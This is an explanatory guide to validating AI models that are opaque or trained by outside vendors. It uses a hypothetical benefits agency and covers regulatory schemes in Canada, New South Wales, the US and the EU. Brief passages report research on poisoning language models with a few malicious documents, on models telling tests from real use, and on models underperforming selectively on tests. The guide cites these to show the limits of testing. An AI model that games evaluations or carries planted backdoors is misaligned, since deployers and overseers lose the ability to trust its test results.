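# Validating AI models that cannot be explained or were trained by an outside vendor

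## What is hidden when a model is opaque or trained by someone else

Organisations use AI models to score loan applications, flag doubtful claims, read medical scans and summarise documents. Such a model is software that uses patterns learned from examples to turn an input, such as a claim form, into an output, such as a risk score or a paragraph of text. Its outputs can be hard to check if nobody can explain how the model produces them, or if the organisation that relies on it had no part in training it.

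A model is opaque if nobody can explain, in terms a person can check, how it turns inputs into outputs, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. A vendor-trained model is trained by a party other than the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the model in its own work and answers for the result. Many laws and internal policies require more tests, limits, reviews and rights of appeal for opaque or vendor-trained models than for models that people can explain and whose training they know. Much of the work these extra controls require is validation, which means gathering evidence that a model's outputs are accurate enough for one stated use.

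### A benefits agency and its two models

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 50,000 claims a year, 10% of them ineligible. It buys a model that flags claims likely to be ineligible. Nobody at the agency can trace how the model produces its flags, and the vendor trained it on records the agency has never seen. The vendor reports 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

Both figures compare the model with ground truth, the correct answer for a case, established independently of the model. Here that might be the finding of an experienced officer who has gone through the whole file without knowing whether the model flagged it. Then:

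- sensitivity = ineligible claims that the model flags ÷ all ineligible claims
- specificity = eligible claims that the model leaves unflagged ÷ all eligible claims
- positive predictive value = ineligible claims that the model flags ÷ all claims that it flags

A caseworker reviewing a flagged claim mostly wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged claims that are actually ineligible, but the vendor has not reported it. The vendor could not calculate it for this agency from sensitivity and specificity alone, because it also depends on how common ineligible claims are among the agency's applicants.

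The agency also uses a vendor's language model to summarise claim files for caseworkers. This model is harder to score because a long file has no single correct summary, and a summary can read well even if it leaves out the one letter that decides the case.

Mistakes in this work accumulate. The Australian government agreed to refund or cancel 470,000 debts it had wrongly levied through an automated system known as Robodebt (Andrews, 2022, *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

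### How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote down

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules. If the agency's old software refuses a claim because the claimant's savings exceed a limit, someone can find the line of code that sets the limit and check it against the law.

To train a claim-flagging model, a vendor collects past claims and labels each one "eligible" or "ineligible". The model starts with more or less arbitrary weights, the numbers that set how strongly each piece of information counts. It scores a claim, and an algorithm compares the score with the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the vendor stops and keeps the weights. The model consists of those weights and contains no written rule about savings or anything else.

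Whether a person can read the numbers depends on how the model combines them. In a linear model the score is a plain weighted sum:

score = b + w₁ × savings + w₂ × income + w₃ × household size + …

Each weight belongs to one item on the form, so a reader can spot a weight with the wrong sign. A neural network has layers of small processing units, and each layer takes the previous layer's results as its input. A weight deep inside the network multiplies a value that earlier layers have already mixed from many items, so it doesn't belong to any single item on the form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training finds the patterns at every layer without programmers specifying them.

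Language models go through more stages. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general material (pretraining), then train it further on narrower data and reward the outputs that people prefer (post-training). They then add filters, search tools and an interface, and keep updating the model after release. Different companies sometimes do different stages. The agency's vendor may well have built its summariser on another firm's base model, in which case the vendor knows little more about the pretraining data than the agency does.

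Developers admit that they do not fully understand their models either. Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarises a financial document, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why" it picks certain words or occasionally makes a mistake. His essay argues for more research of a kind Anthropic does, so he had some reason to stress the problem. But a company gains little by telling customers that it cannot explain its product's errors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the inner workings of these models as poorly understood.

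### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the complexity of the model itself. They have different remedies, but people who write rules about "black boxes" often treat them as one problem.

When a model is opaque because information about it is kept secret, disclosure solves the problem. Andrews describes a tenant in Connecticut whose landlord refused to let her disabled son move in with her because of an automated screening tool that gave no reasons. The reason, which came out later, was a shoplifting charge, since dropped, from some years before the accident that disabled him. He spent a year longer in a nursing home than he needed to. Seeing what was wrong with the decision required knowing the reason for it, but no statistical expertise.

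Training or hiring can fix a lack of expertise. A caseworker may not understand the weighted sum above, but an analyst can teach her to read it in an afternoon. In practice, lack of expertise tends to occur alongside secrecy. Andrews observes that front-line government staff have little means of working out the rationale behind a decision from opaque software, and commercial-in-confidence terms often shield the same software from scrutiny. Teaching those staff to read a model doesn't help while the contract prevents them from seeing it.

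A complex model can remain hard to understand even if the vendor hands over every weight and the agency hires the engineers who trained it. Anyone who tried to trace an output back through a language model would still face what KWM's *Risks of Gen AI*, a guide from the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes as a long list of numbers with no clear intuitive meaning. The guide also warns against the common mistake of assuming that someone who knows exactly which algorithm turned the training data into the model also understands the model. Separate methods can produce post-hoc explanations, which account for an output after the fact, but these are approximations.

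So a deployer should find out why a model is opaque before writing a control. A contract clause that requires the source code and weights may help a great deal with a secret scoring formula, but with a large neural network it mainly lets the deployer run better tests.

### Opaque and vendor-trained are separate properties

Rules and procurement forms often treat "black box" and "third-party" as one worry. They come apart easily:

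| | The deployer trained it | A vendor trained it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable | A short decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) that the agency's analysts fitted to its own past claims | A points score with published weights that a vendor fitted to another country's claims |
| Opaque | A neural network that the agency trained on its own past claims | The vendor's language model that summarises claim files |

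The agency cannot follow how its own neural network reaches a flag, but it knows where the training records came from, which years they cover, who decided that a claim was ineligible, and which claims were dropped because a field was blank. Anyone can read the weights in the vendor's points score and object to a silly one, but the weights don't show whether the people in the training data resembled the agency's claimants. A weight that was sensible for a country with a different housing benefit can look reasonable and still be wrong for the agency's claimants.

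If a vendor keeps a simple points score secret, the model is opaque to everyone outside the firm until the vendor publishes the weights. This is one reason opacity and outside training often occur together, as they do in both of the agency's models.

### What a deployer loses when a vendor does the training

The agency does not know where the training data came from or how it was collected. A model trained on records from a region with a young population, or from before a change in the law, can perform well in that setting but poorly in the agency's.

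Labelling choices are also hidden, which may be the most serious loss for a claims model. "Ineligible" in the vendor's records might mean that a tribunal confirmed the finding, or that an officer suspected something and the claimant gave up. If officers investigated only certain kinds of claim, only those could be labelled ineligible, and the model will have learned whom officers used to investigate.

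The training data may also leave out groups of people. A vendor that drops incomplete records before training may drop most claimants with no fixed address, and the agency would not see this from a single accuracy figure for all claimants.

A single reported figure is hard to interpret without the test history. The agency does not know how many versions the vendor tried, on which data, or whether 90% was the typical result or the best of twelve. The agency also loses control over changes. Developers routinely adjust models after release, and if the vendor makes a silent update, meaning a change it doesn't tell users about, the agency's test results may be for a model it no longer runs.

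*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 points of public disclosure. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the team rewrote many of the indicators and added companies in 2025. But some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, and the index lists year-on-year declines for six companies, including 29 points for Meta and 37 for Mistral.

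The index covers only what companies publish, and a buyer can ask for more before signing a contract. Scores also vary widely, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each, so a deployer that cares about training data has some choice of vendor. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than the rest.

### Why very large datasets make this worse

If a model was trained on a few thousand past claims, a determined analyst could read much of its training data. Pretraining, however, exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A person reading one example a minute without stopping would need about 1,900 years to read a billion. Developers filter these collections with software, so even the vendor knows its data mostly through summaries and samples.

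Not knowing what a model was trained on matters because the choice of pretraining data greatly affects what a system can do and how it tends to behave, according to evidence cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It also treats methods for tracing a behaviour to particular training examples as a subject for research, so an agency that finds a strange habit in its summariser can't count on the vendor to identify the documents that caused it.

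The size of the training data also makes it hard to keep test material out. Data collected from across the internet may well include published test questions and their answers, and this contamination can make a model look better than it is. Wan and colleagues found that no company in the index adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small and roughly constant number of malicious documents could corrupt the language models they studied, however much clean data was in the training set. A vendor's assurance that nearly all its data is clean is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

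### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

The best-known example of an error that accuracy figures did not reveal is thirty years old and did not involve a vendor. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home.

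Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On that evidence, the neural network should have gone into trial.

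A colleague's less accurate system was learning readable rules from the same kind of data. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recounts that the team took this rule to the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia tend to seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have denied asthmatics the care that lowered their risk.

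Testing could not have exposed the problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients. The asthmatics among them had also received intensive care and mostly lived, so predictions that they were low-risk usually counted as correct. The recorded outcomes were accurate, but they showed who died under the usual treatment, and the hospitals wanted to know who would die without it.

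The team could have repaired the neural network, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they set it aside because they could not tell what else it had learned. They reasoned that pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe. They used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same asthma pattern but stored it in a single weight that anyone could change.

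Later work bore out the worry. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a newer kind of interpretable model, in which the risk score is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + … + a few pair terms

A doctor can examine each curve separately. The curves showed the asthma effect again, along with apparent benefits from chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana adds heart disease to the list. The team suspects that these apparent benefits have the same cause as the asthma effect. The rule-based system of the 1990s had not found the effects for chest pain and heart disease. The new model was also slightly more accurate than logistic regression on these patients, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843.

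The case has limits as evidence. The team inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern because simpler models had found it in the data, but nobody confirmed this by inspecting the network itself. The network was never put into use, so no patient was harmed, though *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) judges that even the accurate, readable model would probably have badly underestimated the danger to an asthmatic who had not already been treated. Reading a model also helps only if the reader knows enough to notice when something is wrong. The asthma error is easy to spot, but most people might miss a misleading weight on, say, blood sodium.

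Caruana also points out that whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. An insurer forecasting deaths among patients who will get the usual care should keep the pattern because it improves the forecast, but a hospital deciding whom to send home must remove it.

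## Deciding whether a model needs extra controls

There is a good argument for rules that treat opacity or outside training as a reason for extra controls, even if calling a pattern like the asthma one an error depends on how the model is used. The argument supports some controls much better than others.

### The argument for extra controls

The argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can foresee an opaque model's errors by inspecting it.
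2. People whom an output harms cannot contest reasons that nobody can state.
3. If a vendor trained the model, most of the evidence that it works comes from a company that profits from selling it.
4. A deployer therefore needs extra controls for opaque or vendor-trained models.

An analyst at the benefits agency can't tell from the claim-flagging model's weights that it will flag people who move house often. She has to test it on cases, and she will only try the kinds she thinks of. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* points out that an output may depend on thousands or millions of factors, and that complex systems fail in ways people don't expect. For example, image recognition software can give different answers for two pictures that look identical.

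Opaque models also typically call for larger and more representative sets of training and validation cases than interpretable ones, because they can more easily memorise their training cases. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) notes that a deep neural network can memorise any small training set, even one with completely random labels. If the vendor shuffled the labels on 2,000 old claims, so that "ineligible" meant nothing, a large enough network could still learn to reproduce every label, which a points score with ten weights couldn't do. The network would look perfect on those claims and be useless on new ones.

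A claimant needs a specific reason to contest a decision. If the agency tells her that her savings exceed the limit, she can produce a bank statement, but if it tells her only that the model flagged her, she has nothing to dispute. US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an applicant. According to *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 conference, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that this duty applies equally to lenders using black-box models. The bureau later withdrew the circular as guidance, but the duty comes from a statute and its regulation.

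However, a reason for a decision is different from an account of how the model works. A caseworker who opens a flagged file and finds undeclared savings can state that reason without knowing why the model flagged the claim, and the claimant can dispute it. The claimant still can't learn why the agency picked her file. That matters if the model flags one group disproportionately, but it is a smaller problem than losing a benefit for no stated reason. Opacity harms claimants most if the agency acts on the flag alone.

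A vendor's interests can bias the evidence even if it doesn't lie, because it chooses the test cases, the model version and the figure that goes in the brochure. A deployer's own developers also want their project to succeed, so they can introduce the same bias, though to a lesser degree. Opacity makes the problem worse. If the agency could read the model, it could check some of the vendor's claims without running tests. With an opaque model, most of the evidence is test results, and so far the vendor has produced all of them.

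### The comparison with human experts

Human judgement is opaque too, since nobody can trace how an experienced officer comes to doubt a claim. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes the view that human explanations are stories people make up afterwards for an audience, so regulators should judge algorithms purely on their performance. It adds that this view isn't widely shared. *The Open-Box Fallacy* argues more mildly and convincingly that nobody needs a theory of how a surgeon thinks before authorising her to operate.

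A surgeon needs more than a single success rate to be authorised to operate. She has passed examinations and practised under supervision. Someone monitors her results, patients can sue her, and a professional body can withdraw her right to practise. A new model from a vendor has none of these safeguards unless the deployer or a regulator supplies them. The comparison with surgeons is therefore a good argument against demanding to inspect the model's inner workings, but it supports the other extra controls.

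Someone who passes an examination can usually handle tasks close to the ones it covered, but this is much less true of AI models. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who didn't. It also cites language models that recognise letters but can't reliably count them. The paper concludes that a model should be authorised only for one use in one setting, never in general. A good result on housing claims would therefore not be grounds for the agency to authorise the model for disability claims.

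The need for extra controls also depends on how many decisions the model makes. A model that has learned to misapply a rule repeats the mistake across all 50,000 claims, while a caseworker who misunderstands the same rule gets some of her own claims wrong, and a colleague may notice.

### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. The philosopher Alex John London used this in 2019 to argue that medicine should not insist on explanations from accurate models. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) makes the same comparison and concludes that rigorous validation is far more useful to end-users than explainability.

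The comparison with drugs sets a high standard of evidence, though. A new drug goes through randomised trials in stages, and its makers and regulators keep monitoring it after release. The equivalent for the agency would be to give caseworkers the model's flags on a random half of claims, withhold them on the rest, and compare how many final decisions were right in each half. The vendor has offered only two percentages from its own records. A vendor's model can also change overnight, unlike a drug's formula.

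Even medicine doesn't always meet this standard for software. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a 2024 review of 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Only 62 of them (9.0%) had documents that included a prospective study for surveillance after release.

The pneumonia case shows another weakness of trials. A trial that sent patients home on the neural network's advice might well have exposed the asthma pattern, but only after some asthmatics got sicker. Reading the simpler models exposed it before any patient was at risk. Testing in stages reduces this harm but doesn't eliminate it, so an explanation has some value even to a deployer willing to run a proper trial.

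### Showing reliability without an explanation

Durán and Jongsma argued in 2021 that people can have good grounds for trusting a medical algorithm's reliability without being able to explain its outputs. In *Beyond Explainability* (2025), Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel build a policy on a similar idea. They sort systems by validity, meaning reliability and consistency, and by explainability. A valid but opaque diagnostic tool can be useful, but they consider an explainable system unsuitable for high-stakes work if nobody has fully validated it. They add that a poor explanation can do harm by leading users to trust advice they haven't checked.

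*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) adapts an approach from aircraft certification, proposing statistical tools that compute an upper bound on a system's true failure rate without access to its internals. Such a bound would be much more useful to the agency than the word "validated", but its reliability is limited by how closely the cases used to compute it match the cases the agency will meet.

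Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel concede that validation must not be used to justify keeping models opaque, that developers should invest in explainability where the cost is reasonable, and that it is still unclear how far anyone can assess validity in systems that change. They also accept that errors in a valid but opaque system are hard to trace. Their case rests on earlier literature and a comparison of regulations, with no experiment showing that validated opaque models do less harm in use.

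However, *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that behavioural tests alone cannot verify the safety claims that regulators now want verified. It proposes extending existing voluntary arrangements for access before release. *The Open-Box Fallacy* itself reports evidence that tests can be unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and other researchers have prompted or trained models to underperform selectively on tests. This is a concern for language models, perhaps including the agency's summariser, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a network that receives twenty numbers from a claim form and returns a score.

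Looking inside a model has its own limits. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazard information in a model's internal representations and getting it to show in the model's outputs. The paper concludes that understanding a model doesn't guarantee control over it.

### What each side requires at low and high stakes

Most of these objections attack the demand for an explanation, and leave the demand for extra controls standing. *The Open-Box Fallacy* is probably stricter about controls than many of the rules it criticises. Its authors score a deployment 1 or 0 on each of six components: a defined domain, outputs that someone can check, monitoring, a named accountable party, a way for affected people to get reasons and appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the model. The overall score is the minimum:

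coverage = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A single zero blocks authorisation, so excellent accuracy can't make up for having no appeal.

Suppose the agency uses an opaque model to route incoming letters to the right desk, and a mistake delays a letter by a day. People who worry about opacity and people who think validation is enough would both ask for a short test and occasional spot checks. Neither group would have a reason to demand an explanation of the model's weights.

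Suppose a flag stops a claimant's payments. Someone who worries about opacity would want the agency to use an interpretable model if one performs well enough, or at least to forbid any suspension without a reason that a person has found in the file. Someone who trusts validation would allow the opaque model after a prospective trial, with monitoring and a right of appeal. But a claimant needs a stated reason to appeal against, so this side must require one too. The two sides still disagree about whether very good test results can make up for being unable to check the model for another asthma rule. For payments that people live on, test results alone probably aren't enough, because the tests may have the same blind spot as the data.

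### How Canada scores opacity and outside training

Canadian federal departments have to turn judgements like these into a number. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, is a mandatory questionnaire that assigns an automated decision system to one of four impact levels. A higher level brings heavier duties, including the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement. The raw score comes from 65 risk questions in six areas. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions as of spring 2025, including those on opacity and outside training:

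| Area | Maximum points | Share of 169 | Questions on opacity or outside training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 22 | 13.0% | None |
| System | 17 | 10.1% | Who developed it; who configured it |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8.9% | Whether it is a trade secret; whether it is hard to interpret or explain |
| Decision | 8 | 4.7% | None |
| Impact | 52 | 30.8% | Whether the part of the organisation that uses it also developed it |
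| Data | 55 | 32.5% | Who collected the training data; whether the data represent the clients |

Secrecy and difficulty of explanation can together add at most 15 points, the maximum for the whole algorithm area. Those points alone are far too few to take a project out of Level I, which runs up to 25%, so opacity mostly matters in this system when a project is already close to a boundary.

Level II covers 26% to 50% of the maximum, Level III 51% to 75% and Level IV anything higher. Departments can also earn up to 77 points for mitigation measures. If they earn at least 80% of these, which takes 62 points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Some examples:

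| Raw score | Mitigation points | Score after any deduction | Share of 169 | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84 | 61 or fewer | 84 | 49.7% | II |
| 87 | 61 or fewer | 87 | 51.5% | III |
| 87 | 62 or more | 73.95 | 43.8% | II |
| 99 | 62 or more | 84.15 | 49.8% | II |

(Scores of 85 and 86 come to 50.3% and 50.9%, which fall between the published bands.)

A project with 61 of the 77 mitigation points gets no deduction, and one more point earns the full deduction, which can lower the impact level. The points don't have to come from measures that deal with opacity. A department with no way of producing reasons for individual outputs could still reach 62 points through consultations, audit trails and privacy work.

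### A published assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show how the department answered an older version of the questionnaire for a system similar to the agency's. The department receives about 300,000 requests a year to recalculate employment insurance claims. It trained a model to sort them by whether they would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that it could close the requests that would not change the benefit and assign officers to the rest.

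The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. A person can follow one tree, but following hundreds is much harder. The department still answered "No" when asked whether the process would be difficult to interpret or explain, and scored 0. It also scored 0 for trade secrecy, and 1 point each for the training data and the input data, both of which it had collected itself. It answered "No" again when asked whether the system could produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations. Because this was a mitigation question, the answer earned no points but did not raise the risk score.

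The project's raw score was 30, and 18 of those points came from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information (4 points) or draws on several sources (4 points). The result was Level I, which required no peer review and allowed decisions without direct human involvement. The form lists points only for the answers the department chose, so it doesn't show how many points a "Yes" on secrecy or explainability would have added.

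Some of the department's other answers seem to understate the risk. It rated the effects of an error as reversible, probably brief and of little economic consequence. In the worst case it describes, the model marks a claim as unchanged when the claimant is due a higher benefit. The department planned random manual checks on such claims, and officers recalculate if a claimant asks, but she might never find out about the error because she would have to suspect something before asking.

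The form also lists the model as identifying claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, or that 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged are correctly marked. If the second meaning is right, one in ten closed claims should have led to a different benefit.

### When the deployer doesn't know the answer

A department that buys a vendor's product often can't answer questions about it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments in that position to select the lowest-scoring option. The page with this instruction gives no reason for it. Selecting that option may be a sensible way to get a first result at the design stage, before anyone has picked a vendor, but the instruction isn't limited to that stage.

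It can reward ignorance. Imagine that the benefits agency were Canadian and had scored 84 points, with the lowest option wherever it knew nothing about the vendor's model. It then asks the vendor who collected the training data and whether the algorithm is a trade secret, and the true answers add three points. The score is now 87, and the agency has moved from Level II to Level III by doing its homework. (The three points are invented, but any honest answer above the lowest option has this effect.)

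Departments must complete the assessment again before the system goes into production, publish the final results, and provide documents to support their answers if asked. Under the 2025 wording, they can answer "Unsure", with a written explanation, when asked whether the data are representative and whether they contain biases, but the questions on secrecy and explainability allow only "Yes" or "No".

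Other governments handle unanswered questions differently. The Australian Capital Territory's *ACT AI Assurance Framework* tells project teams to treat them as midrange risk, start with a pilot and watch closely for harm. New South Wales told users to assume elevated risk when unsure, in guidance it has since replaced. The Canadian rule is the most convenient of the three and the worst suited to vendor-trained models. A deployer that borrows the Canadian questionnaire can fix this by scoring it twice, once with the lowest option for every unknown and once with the highest. If both totals give the same level, the missing answers don't matter much. If they differ, the deployer knows which questions to ask the vendor and should use the higher level until it gets answers.

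### New South Wales drops its explainability trigger

New South Wales went further than Canada on opacity in guidance that has since been replaced. *The NSW AI Assessment Framework* (NSW Government, July 2024 version) listed seven questions for anyone proposing an AI system, and a "Yes" to any of them meant potentially elevated risk and additional mitigation. One question was whether a lack of explainability hindered laypeople from understanding the system and technical experts from assessing it. Opacity alone could therefore trigger extra controls, whatever the stakes, as it would have for the agency's letter-routing model.

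The state has since redesigned the framework. According to Digital NSW, the government's digital office, the old assessment could take more than 40 hours and left agencies to judge the level of risk themselves. The new one starts with 16 questions and uses built-in scoring to rate a use as low, medium or high risk.

*Building Trust in Government AI*, by CSIRO, the national science agency that helped with the redesign, separates intrinsic risks from design risks. Intrinsic risks exist whether an AI model, ordinary software or a person does the task. They include irreversible harm and threats to health, safety or fundamental rights, and they make a use high-risk by default. Design risks come from choices that the builders could have made differently. There are seven kinds, including "Control & Transparency", autonomy, data sensitivity and the means of redress. The scoring also accounts for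 dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no redress. Opacity therefore still counts as a risk, but one that good design can reduce, and the system's purpose matters more.

The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services. The chatbot would rate as high-risk because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people receive. That rating triggers a privacy assessment, cyber security and legal reviews, and referral to an independent committee. Such a chatbot is probably also opaque, but the government doesn't mention that.

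CSIRO reports that the team tested the logic on more than 2,400 use cases. Only 20 of these were reference cases with a known rating, so the total is weak evidence of how often the framework gets the level right. The framework also can't rate a system that nobody has entered. techpartner.news' *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* reports that agencies must now register every use of AI. This requirement is evidently needed, since the trade outlet IDM headlined its story on a report by the state's Audit Office *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*.

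### Banks, clinical software and the EU

According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued with two other US bank regulators on April 17, 2026, a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. How much that risk matters depends on the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. A complex model with a trivial use may need little more than an entry in a list and an occasional check that its use hasn't grown.

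Validators would normally examine a model's theoretical construction, but for some models the guidance suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models as more practical. The guidance says its principles still apply when vendors withhold code, data or methods. Sound practice is for the bank to understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, have someone validate it, and compare its outputs with what actually happened.

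SR 26-2 replaces guidance from April 2011, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the issuing regulators. The Federal Reserve called the earlier guidance SR 11-7, and many documents still cite it. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

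The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that plan and take actions themselves) as too new and fast-changing. If the benefits agency were a large bank, the guidance would cover its claim-flagging model but not its summariser, although the summariser is harder to explain and score. The Federal Reserve expects banks to rely on their own risk management for such tools. The OCC bulletin announces a future request for information on banks' use of AI, which would come before any new guidance.

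US rules on clinical software come closest to using opacity as a dividing line. *The Open-Box Fallacy* describes the FDA's 2026 guidance on software that advises health professionals. One criterion is whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. Software that meets this and several other conditions falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. Software that fails is subject to the FDA's rules for devices rather than banned. A program that shows a doctor the clinical guideline and test results behind its advice might pass even if she doesn't know how its code works. One that shows only "risk: 82%" would be unlikely to. The criterion therefore concerns whether a person can check the advice, which is a better basis for a rule than whether anyone can explain the model.

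The EU AI Act instead sorts systems by what people use them for. Its high-risk areas include credit, employment, education, law enforcement and eligibility for essential public benefits. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release, and they apply to a points score as well as to a neural network. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for these duties as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as benefits decisions, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

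### A decision table

A deployer can combine these approaches. How much evidence and review a use needs should depend on its stakes and how reversible its effects are, as it largely does in the EU and now in New South Wales, while the kind needed should depend on whether the model is opaque or was trained by an outside vendor. An opaque model can't be checked by reading it, so the deployer needs more testing and reasons that a person finds independently. For a model trained by a vendor, the deployer needs documents from the vendor, tests the vendor didn't run, and notice of changes.

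"Stakes" here means the worst harm a wrong output can do to someone before anybody corrects it. An error is easy to reverse only if the deployer can fully undo the harm and is likely to find out that it needs to. If a claimant is underpaid and never learns of the mistake, the deployer is unlikely to find out either, so the error is not easy to reverse even if paying her back would take five minutes.

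| | Interpretable, trained in-house | Opaque, trained in-house | Interpretable, vendor-trained | Opaque, vendor-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low stakes, easy to reverse | Ordinary software testing | Test on a sample of the deployer's cases; spot checks | Ask what the training data cover; test on a sample | Test on a sample before use and after known updates; spot checks |
| High stakes or hard to reverse, but not both | Independent expert reads the model; appeal | Independent test with results by group; a person finds a reason in the file before acting; appeal | Independent expert reads the model; vendor's data and test records; independent test; appeal | Vendor's data and test records; independent test by group; a person finds a reason before acting; notice of updates; appeal |
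| High stakes and hard to reverse | All of the above, and a limited pilot | All of the above, and a pilot; only if no interpretable model does well enough | All of the above, and a pilot; no purchase if the vendor withholds the records | All of the above, and a pilot; only if no interpretable model does well enough and the vendor supplies the records |

"All of the above" means the controls in the same column. A deployer that doesn't know whether a model is opaque, or who trained it, should use the right-hand column until it finds out.

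The same model can belong in different rows depending on how it is used. The agency's flagging model belongs in the middle row if a flag only puts a claim in a queue for a caseworker while payments continue. A wrong flag then causes the claimant some worry and a few letters, but many wrong flags may fall on the same group. The model belongs in the bottom row if a flag stops payments, because back-payment six weeks later doesn't undo an eviction. The summariser belongs in the top row if caseworkers use it to find the right letter in a file and then read the letter. It moves to the bottom row if they start deciding claims from the summary alone, which could happen without anyone at the agency choosing it.

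## What to get from the vendor before testing

Several cells of the decision table call for records that only the vendor has. A deployer has the most leverage to get them before it signs a contract, so the benefits agency should ask both of its vendors for five things at that stage:

1. what the vendor built the model to do, and the failures it already knows about
2. a description of the training data and of how the vendor labelled it
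3. test results, with sample sizes and separate results for subgroups
4. the version history
5. the right to run its own tests

The list starts with the answers that can save the most work. The agency can read a page on known failures in ten minutes and decide against buying the model, while a proper test may take weeks. But the agency should keep the right to test, even if it gives up other items on the list, so it can check whether the other four answers are true.

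### Useful answers and vague ones

A statement of intended use should name the decision, the people it affects and what the user does with the output. If the vendor built the claim-flagging model to pick paid claims for a routine audit, a false flag didn't stop anyone's payment, so the vendor had little reason to keep false flags rare. The agency should then be wary of letting a flag stop payments. The vendor should also list known failures, which give the agency its first test cases. If the model does badly on self-employed claimants, the agency can start there. An answer is too vague if it says only that the model "supports better decisions across the public sector" or has no known limitations. Every model has limitations, so a vendor that lists none either hasn't looked for them or hasn't disclosed them.

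The description of the training data should cover the country, the years, the number of cases, what the vendor dropped, and who decided that a claim was ineligible. The agency can then judge how closely the claimants in the data resemble its own, which it can't do from a description like "millions of high-quality records from diverse sources". The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells Australian government teams to consider whether a model trained on US-centric data is likely to be reliable on Australian matters. The summariser's vendor probably can't describe the pretraining data, but it can name the base model and describe the documents it added.

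Test results need counts as well as percentages. A sensitivity of 90% could mean that the model found 18 of 20 ineligible claims or 1,800 of 2,000. In the first case the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, and in the second from 89% to 91%. Results for subgroups matter just as much:

| | Ineligible claims in the test | Flagged | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
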